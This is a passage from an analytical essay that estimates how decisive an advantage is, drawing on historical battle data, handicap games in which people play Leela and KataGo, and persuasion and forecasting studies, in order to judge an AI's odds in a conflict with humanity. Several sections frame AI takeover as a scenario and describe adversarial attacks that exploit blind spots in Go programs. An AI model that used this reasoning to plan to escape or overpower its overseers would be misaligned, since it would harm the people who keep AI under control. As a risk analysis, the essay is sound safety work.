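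Mildenberger and Pietri compared four formulas, and the relative difference form predicted the battles best. This supports the idea that the ratio of the forces matters rather than the absolute lead, but it doesn't determine the chances in a very unequal battle. In a simple version, a side's chance is 1/2 plus a weight, β, times its lead as a share of the total input. The meaning of an overwhelming advantage depends on β:

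| β | Chance at 10 to 1 | Chance at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.5% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

The same formula can give the weaker side a permanent one-in-five chance or no chance. Players in a virtual world risk only game assets, so they may accept fights that a real army would avoid. Their battles could therefore provide better data for estimating a formula but worse data for predicting when people would fight.

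### European battles and the Second World War

Hwang estimated m for 315 European battles from a catalogue published in 1908. He describes them as seventeenth-century battles, although 108 are from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The input is the number of troops on each side, and the regression allows for differences between armies and between wars. Each battle has one winner and one loser, so a simulated coin toss decided which army to treat as side 1.

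The estimate of m is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.94. At 0.70, an army with twice its enemy's troops would win 62% of the time, and one with ten times as many would win 83%. When Hwang instead entered each battle twice, once from each side, and corrected for the duplication, the estimate was 0.80.

His data do distinguish between the ratio and difference forms, because the armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 troops. When both formulas are fitted to the data, the recorded results are about 300,000 times as probable under the ratio form as under the difference form. The ratio form still predicted only 68% of the winners correctly, compared with 65% for the difference form, so troop numbers mattered but left a lot unexplained.

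For the Second World War, Hwang's estimate is 3.42, nearly five times as high. A twofold advantage would then win 91% of the time, and the regression predicted 84% of the results correctly. But these data give ratios of combat power, an index that accounts for weapons and circumstances as well as troops, so the higher estimate may not mean that war had become much more decisive. Dupuy, the military historian whom Hirshleifer cited, developed such measures to explain the results of battles, so their close relationship with those results is partly to be expected.

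The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Hwang lists 188 observations, but the median ratio is exactly 1 and the smallest is the inverse of the largest. The data therefore appear to be 94 engagements, each entered twice, once from each side. If so, the standard error should be about 0.96 rather than the reported 0.68, and m could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.3.

*Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) provides another check on the effect of the input measure, using a larger collection of battles. It compares troop numbers in 543 of the 660 battles in a US Army database covering 1600 to 1982.

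| Attacker's troops relative to defender's | Battles | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 106 | 68% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 38 | 66% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 63 | 62% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 88 | 61% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 104 | 49% |
| 1 or less | 144 | 51% |

The relationship is weak. If typical ratios in the top and bottom rows were 4.5 to 1 and 0.7 to 1, m would be about 0.4. For the Second World War alone, attackers won 71% of battles in the top row and 31% in the bottom row, so the same ratios would give an m of roughly 0.9. That is far below Hwang's 3.42 for the same war. Much of the gap between his two estimates therefore probably comes from replacing headcounts with combat power.

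The next table shows what each estimate would mean for much larger advantages.

| Data | Input | m | Chance at 10 to 1 | Weaker side's chance at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yigit, all wars | Troops | about 0.4 | 72% | 1 in 17 |
| Hwang, European battles | Troops | 0.70 | 83% | 1 in 127 |
| Yigit, Second World War | Troops | about 0.9 | 89% | 1 in 500 |
| Hwang, Second World War | Combat power | 3.42 | 99.96% | 1 in 18 billion |

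The last column is entirely extrapolated, because the largest combat power ratio in Hwang's data is 7.5 to 1 and the most unequal Second World War battle in Yigit's is about 16 to 1.

### How bad measurement lowers m

Errors in the recorded ratio usually make contests look less decisive than they are. In many battles that appear extremely unequal, an error has exaggerated the difference. The favourite's real advantage is smaller than recorded, so it wins less often than the recorded ratio would suggest, which flattens the fitted line. If random errors account for half the variation in the logarithm of the recorded ratio, the estimated m will be about half the true value. Hwang's 0.70 would then correspond to a true m of about 1.4.

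Leaving out effectiveness has a similar result even when the headcounts are exact. Suppose m is 3 for armies of known effectiveness, but one army is typically 2.7 times as effective as the other and historians don't know which. A regression on headcounts alone would give an m of about 1.5, because it would treat the differences in quality as luck. This lower m suits a forecast about two armies of unknown quality. It would be wrong for an AI whose θ we have already estimated, because it would count the uncertainty about quality twice.

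How well capability predicts the outcome of a dispute between states depends on how it is measured. Political scientists often use a capability ratio built from figures such as population, energy use, steel production and military spending. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that this ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it performed about ten times better. The standard ratio therefore predicts poorly partly because it combines the data badly, so its poor predictions don't show that material capability is unimportant.

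Counts of soldiers and guns also leave out entirely how armies use them. Hwang summarises the argument of Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) that results in modern war depend heavily on "force employment", the doctrine and tactics that armies use. Superior numbers can be almost irrelevant if the other side uses its forces much better. An army that spreads out and uses cover may survive a bombardment that would destroy an army with the same number of soldiers and guns standing in the open.

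Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, tried to include factors other than force size in an analysis of battles from 1600 to 1973. According to Jia and Skaperdas, they estimated that better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by 45 percentage points, better morale by 27, better military intelligence by 26 and better logistics by 20. Raising the force ratio by 1 from its average of 2.2 added only 5 points. Technology had no clear effect, perhaps because most opponents had similar weapons.

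Taken at face value, the estimated effect of leadership is far larger than that of numbers. If attackers win 60% of battles at the average force ratio, the 5-point effect of numbers corresponds to an m of about 0.5. Better leadership that raised an attacker's chance of winning from 30% to 75% would multiply its odds by 7. To get the same improvement from numbers at an m of 0.5, the attacker would need 49 times as many troops.

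It is hard to believe that good generals are worth that much. Military historians rated leadership after the battles, knowing who had won, so they may have given winning commanders too much credit. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam doubt that this bias is severe, because few of the historians' ratings are strongly related to the results. Errors in measuring troop numbers could also explain part of the 49, since they lower the estimate of m and make every other advantage look larger when we convert it into troops.

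### Fights that never happen

Yigit points out that battles usually happen only when each side thinks it has some chance of winning. As with the three-to-one rule, the records therefore contain few hopeless attacks, and outnumbered attackers often had some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops.

In a simple example of how this distorts m, half of all attackers are ordinary (θ = 1) and half are superior (θ = 4). The true m is 2, and historians record only troop numbers. The table shows how often attackers win when they have half or twice as many troops as the defender.

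| | Half the numbers | Twice the numbers | Estimated m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attackers | 20% | 80% | 2 |
| Superior attackers | 80% | 98% | 2 |
| Both kinds, all attack | 50% | 89% | 1.5 |
| Both kinds, but ordinary attackers don't attack when outnumbered | 80% | 89% | 0.5 |

Mixing the two kinds of attacker lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.5, and selection lowers it to 0.5. Numbers matter so much that ordinary armies refuse to fight without superior numbers, but an analyst relying on the estimate of 0.5 would conclude that they hardly matter.

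Something like this probably happened in Yigit's data. Attackers with no more troops than the defender won 51% of their battles, although the three-to-one rule would make them clear underdogs. Their success also varied greatly from war to war, in a way that troop numbers alone can't explain. They won 12 of 13 battles in the Thirty Years' War and all 6 in the Mexican-American War, but only 2 of 14 in the American Civil War and 2 of 10 in the Napoleonic Wars.

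Defenders also choose whether to fight. When a garrison surrenders to an overwhelming force, the attacker wins without a battle, so a dataset of battles omits the victory. Such datasets leave out the most one-sided cases and make superior strength look less decisive than it is. If people gave up whenever an AI had a large enough advantage, the conflicts they did fight would similarly understate how decisive that advantage was.

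Selection can also raise the estimate of m. If commanders attacked with small forces only when they were overconfident, outnumbered attackers would be worse than average and the estimate would be too high. The pattern in Yigit's data suggests that this is less common than the reverse, but correcting for selection properly would require information about the battles that commanders considered and avoided.

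### From armies to intelligence

These studies mostly measure how much an advantage in troops or equipment improves the odds of winning. Their estimates of m apply to an AI only if its intelligence multiplies its resources by some factor θ, which we would still need to estimate separately. With Hwang's m of 0.70 and equal resources, an AI would win 62% of battles if θ were 2 and 96% if θ were 100.

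History contains some evidence about large differences in effectiveness. At Ulundi in 1879, 20,000 Zulus attacked 5,317 much better armed British troops and lost. For the British to have been the favourites, each of their soldiers must have been more than 3.8 times as effective as each attacker. Yigit treats this battle as a biased exception and argues that the force ratio works well once we set such cases aside. That may be reasonable for studying armies with similar weapons, but a conflict with a superior AI would resemble the exceptions more than the other battles.

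Better weapons are only an indirect measure of intelligence, though, because the soldiers who use them need not have invented them. Leadership and force employment are more direct measures, since they depend on planning, anticipating the enemy and coordinating many units. The armies in these records all had human commanders, whose abilities probably differed much less from each other than a very advanced AI's would from a person's.

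Technology may also have changed m over time. Rotte and Schmidt divide warfare since 1600 into seven periods with different weapons and tactics, so a single estimate for all four centuries averages over very different kinds of fighting. A war fought largely by machines could have an m outside the historical range. To separate the effect of intelligence from that of numbers and equipment, researchers need contests in which both sides have the same material resources and differ only in their ability to think.

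## Measuring decisiveness in games between people and machines

In chess and Go, the players start with equal material and differ only in who moves first, so their play decides the result. But strong programs now beat people so reliably that it is hard to tell from the results how large their advantage is. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

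An unbroken run of wins sets only a lower bound on the program's chance of winning a game, which was probably above 86%, or odds of about 6 to 1. We couldn't separate θ from m even if we knew the exact odds, because with equal resources the odds are θ^m.

### How a handicap separates θ from m

Researchers can measure decisiveness by taking resources away from the stronger side until it starts to lose. In the ratio form, the AI's odds are (θ · x_AI / x_H)^m, so the sides are even when θ equals x_H / x_AI. The resource ratio that brings the results to 50% therefore gives θ, and how quickly the results change as the handicap varies around that point gives m, the decisiveness parameter.

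Suppose an AI plays a war game against people who always get 100 units, while the AI gets 100 or fewer. These results are invented:

| AI's units | AI's wins in 100 games | AI's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | unknown |
| 20 | 80 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | −1.39 |

The AI has even odds with 10 units against 100, so θ is 10. Doubling its units to 20 adds 1.39 to its log-odds, which is twice the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69), so m is 2. If the AI had won 67 games with 20 units and 33 with 5, θ would still be 10 but m would be 1. With m at 2, the AI's odds are 100 to 1 when both sides have the same number of units. The first row alone isn't enough to calculate those odds.

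θ is easier to measure than m. This many games would fix θ to within about 15% but leave m anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, so the odds in an even game could be anywhere from 30 to 1 to 300 to 1. That last step also assumes that m stays the same all the way from 10 units to 100.

In Go handicap games, the weaker player places several stones on the board before the game starts. Wang and colleagues consider nine stones so large an advantage that a professional who had them would beat any opponent, human or AI, virtually every time. Together with ELF OpenGo's 20 wins, this puts a professional's break-even handicap between zero and nine stones. Narrowing that range and estimating m would require games at several handicaps in between.

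### People against Leela at material odds

Chess has much better data. Leela Chess Zero is a free program built around a neural network. A group independent of the main project has trained versions of it to play without some of their pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these bots from his home computers on the website Lichess, where they had played over a million games by December 2025.

The table lists results against strong players. Times are minutes for the whole game plus seconds added per move, and a draw counts as half a point.

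| Leela plays without | Opponents | Time | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 + 10 | 18 | 83% |
| A knight | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | blitz | 16 | 88% |
| A rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 + 2 | 14 | 68% |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | mostly 3 + 2 | 59 | 75% |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | 90 + 30 | 31 | 71% |
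| A queen, for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 + 1 | 34 | 41% |

Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives the Lenderman result as 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Kaufman reported Nakamura's matches in a chess forum post, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (lkaufman, 2025). Nakamura also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela played without a queen. Moving from knight odds to rook odds helped him less than he had expected.

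The Jerusalem event is the strictest test, because the players had plenty of time, a chance to win prize money and little opportunity to cheat. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the players ranged from strong club players to an International Master, the title below grandmaster. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Every player who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97% in that game, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

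The latest results come from a public challenge in early 2026, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. In more than 400 further games against masters and grandmasters, only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. The next best result was 25 to 32.

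Handicap games also reveal progress that games on equal terms would not show, because Leela was already winning almost all of those. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the new rook-odds bot at 2,300 to 2,500 on the World Chess Federation's rating scale in games of moderate length. By the end of 2025, the bot was beating grandmasters by wide margins in such games.

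### Pieces and minutes as inputs

To turn these results into θ and m, we need a unit for the handicap. The Leela Chess Zero project values a knight at about 3 pawns, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, which makes a full army worth 37 pawns. It also estimates that, in slow games, a player rated about 2,600 would be even with Leela at knight odds and one rated about 2,400 at rook odds.

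An extra pawn's worth of material adds about 200 rating points, which multiplies the odds of winning by 3.2. Going from rook odds to knight odds increases Leela's army from 33 to 34 pawns' worth of material, or by 3%. For a 3% increase to more than triple the odds, the decisiveness parameter m must be about 39. Against the 2,600-rated player, θ is 37/34, or 1.09, so Leela seems to get only 9% more out of its pieces than a strong grandmaster does.

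Both numbers depend on an arbitrary choice about what to count. If we also gave the king a value of 37, m would be about 81 and θ would be 1.04. The difference form avoids this problem because it needs only the lead in pawns, and it fits equally well because the armies differ so little. Its slope still isn't constant, however. In blitz, an International Master roughly breaks even at queen odds, which implies only about 130 points per pawn between rook and queen odds.

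Thinking time is a more natural unit because it has a true zero. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in blitz and 2,321 in Jerusalem. In a 60-move game, the blitz players had 5 minutes each and the Jerusalem players had 120, or 24 times as much, while Leela moved at blitz speed in both. If the extra time accounts for the 588-point difference, m is about 1.1 for human thinking time. Leela Chess Zero cites a more usual estimate of 500 points between blitz and slow chess, which gives 0.9. Doubling a person's time therefore roughly doubles their odds. The Jerusalem field was young and probably stronger than its ratings, so the 1.1 is more likely to be too high than too low.

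Time handicaps also work between programs. Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* reports a hobbyist's test in which an older program, Houdini 6, scored 50.6% over 400 games against newer programs at time odds of 100 to 1. If Houdini had the extra time, as the result suggests, the newer programs needed only about a hundredth of its time to play about as well.

The many casual games on Lichess could also be used to estimate the slope, but people choose which handicap to play and when to stop, which creates the same selection problem as in records of battles. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots results by human rating for a dozen handicaps, from two knights to a queen and two rooks. It notes that the samples are often small and that the figures probably overstate Leela's performance, and one user with more than a thousand games caused a visible spike.

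Even in Jerusalem, results against Leela seem to vary too little with the human players' ratings. Based on those ratings, the titled players' odds should have been nearly five times those of the other players, but they were only 1.4 times as high. With only 31 games, chance could explain much of the gap. Another possible explanation is that Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to make the handicap fair, so it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

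### Computing power and playing strength

Matches between programs can supply thousands of games at any ratio of resources. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is the standard early study. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method by which a network learns a game entirely by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training and had them play one another.

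Until a network approached perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 rating points. Jones summarised this as winning roughly two games in three with twice the computation, which would mean an m of 1. His slope implies a slightly higher m of 1.25 (500/400), which gives the program with twice the computation 70% of games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, noticed the same discrepancy and put m at about 1.3.

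Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on three other games and found much lower values. The table treats a draw as half a win.

| Game | m | Twice the computation | Ten times | Weaker side at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 1 in 46 |
| Oware | 0.37 | 56% | 70% | 1 in 14 |

The Oware figure is probably too low, because the largest networks failed to train properly. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain why Hex differs from the other games. The difference might come from the games themselves or from how Jones varied the shape of his networks. A later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), points out that developers can use these scaling laws to predict which network size will give the highest rating for a given amount of training computation.

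Jones compared his result to a toy model that works like the research contest described earlier, with one random draw per unit of computation and m equal to 1. He suggested that a Hex program might in effect hold a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its computation, but said that, on the evidence he had, the match between the model and his result was serendipity.

Computation during play also affects the odds of winning. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search, which implies an m of about 1.06 for search. This is close to the estimate for human thinking time in chess, but measurements this different could easily agree by chance.

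All these gains from computation stop at perfect play, and the amount of computation needed to reach it depends on the game. In Hex, each extra row and column added about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. A stronger player can therefore gain a much larger advantage on a large board than on a small one. If an open conflict resembles a very large board, an AI would have a lot of room to improve on human play.

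A program's results against people stop measuring its strength once it wins nearly every game. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that in a game without draws, playing strength can keep rising without limit, while the win rate against any fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. Suppose one program is a thousand times as strong as a person and another is a million times as strong. They win 99.9% and 99.9999% of their games against that person, a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points, but the second program beats the first 99.9% of the time. Fogelson and colleagues note that a budget smartphone can now defeat world chess champions. The extra strength of the best programs therefore already makes almost no difference in a contest with people.

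### How draws compress ratings

Hex has no draws, but chess between strong players has many, and these draws hide differences in strength. Suppose one program wins 15 games out of 100, loses 5 and draws 80. It wins three times as often as it loses, which in a game without draws would be a gap of 191 rating points. With each draw counted as half a win, its score is only 55%, a gap of 35 points.

The score alone doesn't show how much compression there has been. Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, reports that the final of a leading computer chess championship ended 59 to 41. That score could come from 59 wins and 41 losses, or from 18 wins, 82 draws and no losses. The first record would suggest that the two programs were similar in strength, while the second would suggest that the loser couldn't beat the winner.

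Compression lowers the estimate of m because large increases in computation produce small changes in score. Dropping the draws overcorrects in some models. In the promotion contest with two tasks, for example, it doubles m. Leela's odds in Jerusalem were 2.4 to 1 with draws counted as half points and 3.6 to 1 without them. Scores also depend on the human players' goals. Participants in the 2026 challenge found it fairly easy to force a draw by repeating moves, but they had little reason to do so because only a winning score earned the prize. People who needed only to avoid defeat would have done better than the 2026 scores suggest.

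### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Every method so far gives each player one number for strength and assumes that a stronger player beats a weaker one more often than not. Wang and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly by training a neural network, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost the whole group.

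The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% as much computation as KataGo. But it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. No set of ratings can represent all three results, because if the adversary's odds against KataGo are 36 to 1 and amateurs are favourites against the adversary, ratings would imply that amateurs have better than 36 to 1 odds against KataGo.

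People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games and Leela Zero, another strong program, in 6 of 9. He even won after giving the bot nine stones, a handicap with which a professional should be unbeatable, so by the handicap method he would be stronger than any player in history.

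More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. When it searched 4,096 positions per move, the adversary won 97% of games. The adversary won 82% when KataGo searched a million positions and 72% when it searched ten million, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. In the ratio form, these results give an m of only about 0.3 for KataGo's search. If the trend continued, KataGo would need to search roughly 160 million positions per move to win half its games.

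KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. This stopped the original adversary but not new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Positions KataGo searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training | 65,536 | 56% |
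| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The adversary in the last row used less than 5% of the defender's training computation. Another adversary used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games against a network from late 2023 that searched 512 positions. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the result as just short of superhuman and still vulnerable to the original attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect the underlying cause is self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions it misjudges.

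The defences made attacks harder, and the attackers had unusual advantages. They could run KataGo's network on any position and practise against a frozen copy for as long as they wanted. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had practised against. People in a conflict with an AI might have no copy of it to practise on, while the AI could search an enormous record of human behaviour for blind spots.

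Blind spots limit the effect of θ, much as pure luck does. Suppose people have a 5% chance of finding a weakness in time and would win 90% of conflicts in which they found it. They would then win at least 4.5% of all conflicts, however capable the AI was in other respects. An estimate of m from ordinary games would not include this effect, because nobody was looking for a weakness in those games.

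### From the board to open conflict

Fixed rules limit both sides. Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks a million times faster than its opponent still makes only one move at a time, whereas in a war or a cyberattack it could act many times before people responded. But the rules also forbid people to switch the program off. One of the drawn games in Jerusalem ended because Leela's computer crashed. The organisers treated the crash as an accident, but in a real conflict people would try to cause crashes.

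Both players in chess, Go and Hex can also see the whole board. In an open conflict, hidden forces and unreliable reports would add noise and lower m, though they would also give a cleverer side more chances to deceive. Board games also have exact rules that a computer can simulate, so these programs could learn from huge numbers of practice games. An AI planning to take control would have no accurate simulator of the world's response and might get only one attempt.

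The largest difference is that the two sides in chess start with roughly equal material. Even without its queen, Leela has 78% of its army by the values above, so the hardest handicap in these matches is a resource ratio of about 1.3 to 1. An AI that began with a few rented servers against the world's governments would face a ratio thousands of times larger, and the slope from chess gives almost no guidance for a ratio that large.

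## Persuasion, forecasting and security contests between people and AI

Persuasion, forecasting and computer security resemble open conflict more than board games do, because the rules are looser, luck matters more, and the two sides can bring very different amounts of time, money and staff. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

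Not every result in these fields can be turned into odds. A win rate gives odds directly, but a gap in average scores does so only if we also know how much the scores vary. A task success rate, such as 19 tasks out of 20, gives no odds against people unless people attempted the same tasks, and even then the two sides may not have competed directly.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat with either a person or one of several leading AI models, and rate their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were chatting with. The table gives the rise in agreement relative to participants who chatted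 about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

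The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. Many later spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before this coaching and by 4.1 points after it, with each group compared with the AI in its own experiment.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

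These are score gaps. Each conversation involved only one persuader, so none had a winner. A win rate could be calculated by pairing conversations at random and counting how often the one with the AI moved someone further than the one with a debater. If the changes had a standard deviation of 20 points on both sides (an assumed figure), a 4.6-point lead would put the AI ahead in 56% of pairs. If each side held 100 conversations and the higher average won, the AI would win 95% of the time. The same gap therefore gives odds of 1.3 to 1 or 18 to 1, depending on how many conversations make up a contest.

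Hackenburg and colleagues also report that, among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. The AI's odds of converting an opponent were therefore about two to three times as high. But these aren't its odds of beating a rival who speaks to the same audience and can answer its arguments, as happens in an election or a trial.

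The AI normally replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. One condition handicapped the AI, as in chess, by holding it to human length and speed. It then did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. If we count words as the input, the effectiveness ratio θ was therefore close to 1, and the AI's advantage came from writing more.

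The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation and the unrestricted AI about 37, so tripling the number of claims was associated with a gain of 4.2 points in agreement. This gain isn't an estimate of the decisiveness parameter m because it is measured in points of agreement rather than log-odds. The restriction also changed both length and speed, so their separate effects are unknown.

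Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. An AI's chance of winning a vote would therefore depend on how soon after the conversations people voted. The participants had agreed to a long text chat with a stranger, and human persuaders might do better face to face or with an audience that already trusts them.

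### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a four-month forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, who predict outcomes such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The winning developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

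When an AI system takes first place in a large field, it is hard to estimate its odds against the best people, because they may not have entered. One AI system is also more likely to do well by luck when many take part. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such successes to exhibition results.

A rank gives a win rate against a random entrant. In fantasy football, players pick virtual teams that score points from real matches. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) reports that one purpose-built AI finished 67,829th among more than 13 million teams in the 2025–26 season, so its odds of finishing above a random team were about 190 to 1. Early in the next season, teams run by ordinary chatbots averaged 499 points. The average human player had 502, and the top 1,000 averaged about 75 points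 more than the chatbots.

In betting markets, forecasters also compete against live opponents with money at stake. The Hindustan Times article describes an AI developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. We can't infer the odds of winning from this one result without knowing how many others tried something similar and lost.

### Why good forecasters have similar scores

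Forecasters all face the same unpredictable events, which limits how far apart their scores can be. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody could know more than that. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Forecasting 70% gives an average score of 0.21, and forecasting 60% gives 0.22. However intelligent an AI is, it can't average less than 0.21, so it can't beat someone who forecasts 60% by more than 0.01 on average.

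The better forecaster can still win most tournaments. On a single question of this kind, the 70% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. With ties split evenly, the better forecaster wins about 86% of the time over 100 independent questions and about 98% over 400. A 5% difference in scores can therefore mean odds of 6 to 1 or 60 to 1, depending on the number of questions. This limit caps only the score gap, while the luck ceiling caps the chance of winning, so here the win rate keeps rising as questions are added.

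People disagree about how close human forecasters already are to the limit. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks little room for improvement may remain. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep teams evenly matched, so even a large improvement in skill produces a small gain in score. In the sports data, the market's gain over the simple model was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

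### Professional forecasters against AI

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI more directly than the Cup does. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus used each team's median or average forecast and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bots' makers were competing for $50,000.

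The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, or odds of 1.8 to 1. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the professionals led by only 1.25 points per question on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so the data don't establish that the professionals were better. If 1.25 points were the true lead, they would win about 75% of 99-question tournaments and 98% of 1,000-question tournaments.

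The gap between professional forecasters and AI was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer 2026 tournament, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

Adding AI forecasters to a team doesn't always help. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the best single bot, though the differences could be noise, while much larger teams did clearly worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The number of bots is a poor measure of input because the weaker ones lower the average.

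Comparing forecasters by money spent raises a different problem. The Hindustan Times article says a superforecaster prediction can cost $10,000 or more and take a week's work, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the forecasts were equally good, the AI would seem to have a θ of more than 1,000 per dollar. But if extra money barely improved accuracy, m would be close to zero for money. The odds would then be nearly even at any budget, and we couldn't infer θ from a tie.

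### The dispute over superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records in research studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasting accuracy. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the odds are even. The institute had also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from those to newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

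Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. But the objection matters for any estimate of m, because the human side had fewer resources than it would normally use and the study didn't vary those resources.

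Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by 11 August had demonstrably beaten the market price given to them, though the leading AI and the superforecasters came close. Two forecasters who stay near the same price will get similar scores even if one would be much better without it. People and an AI fighting each other would probably have no such price to copy.

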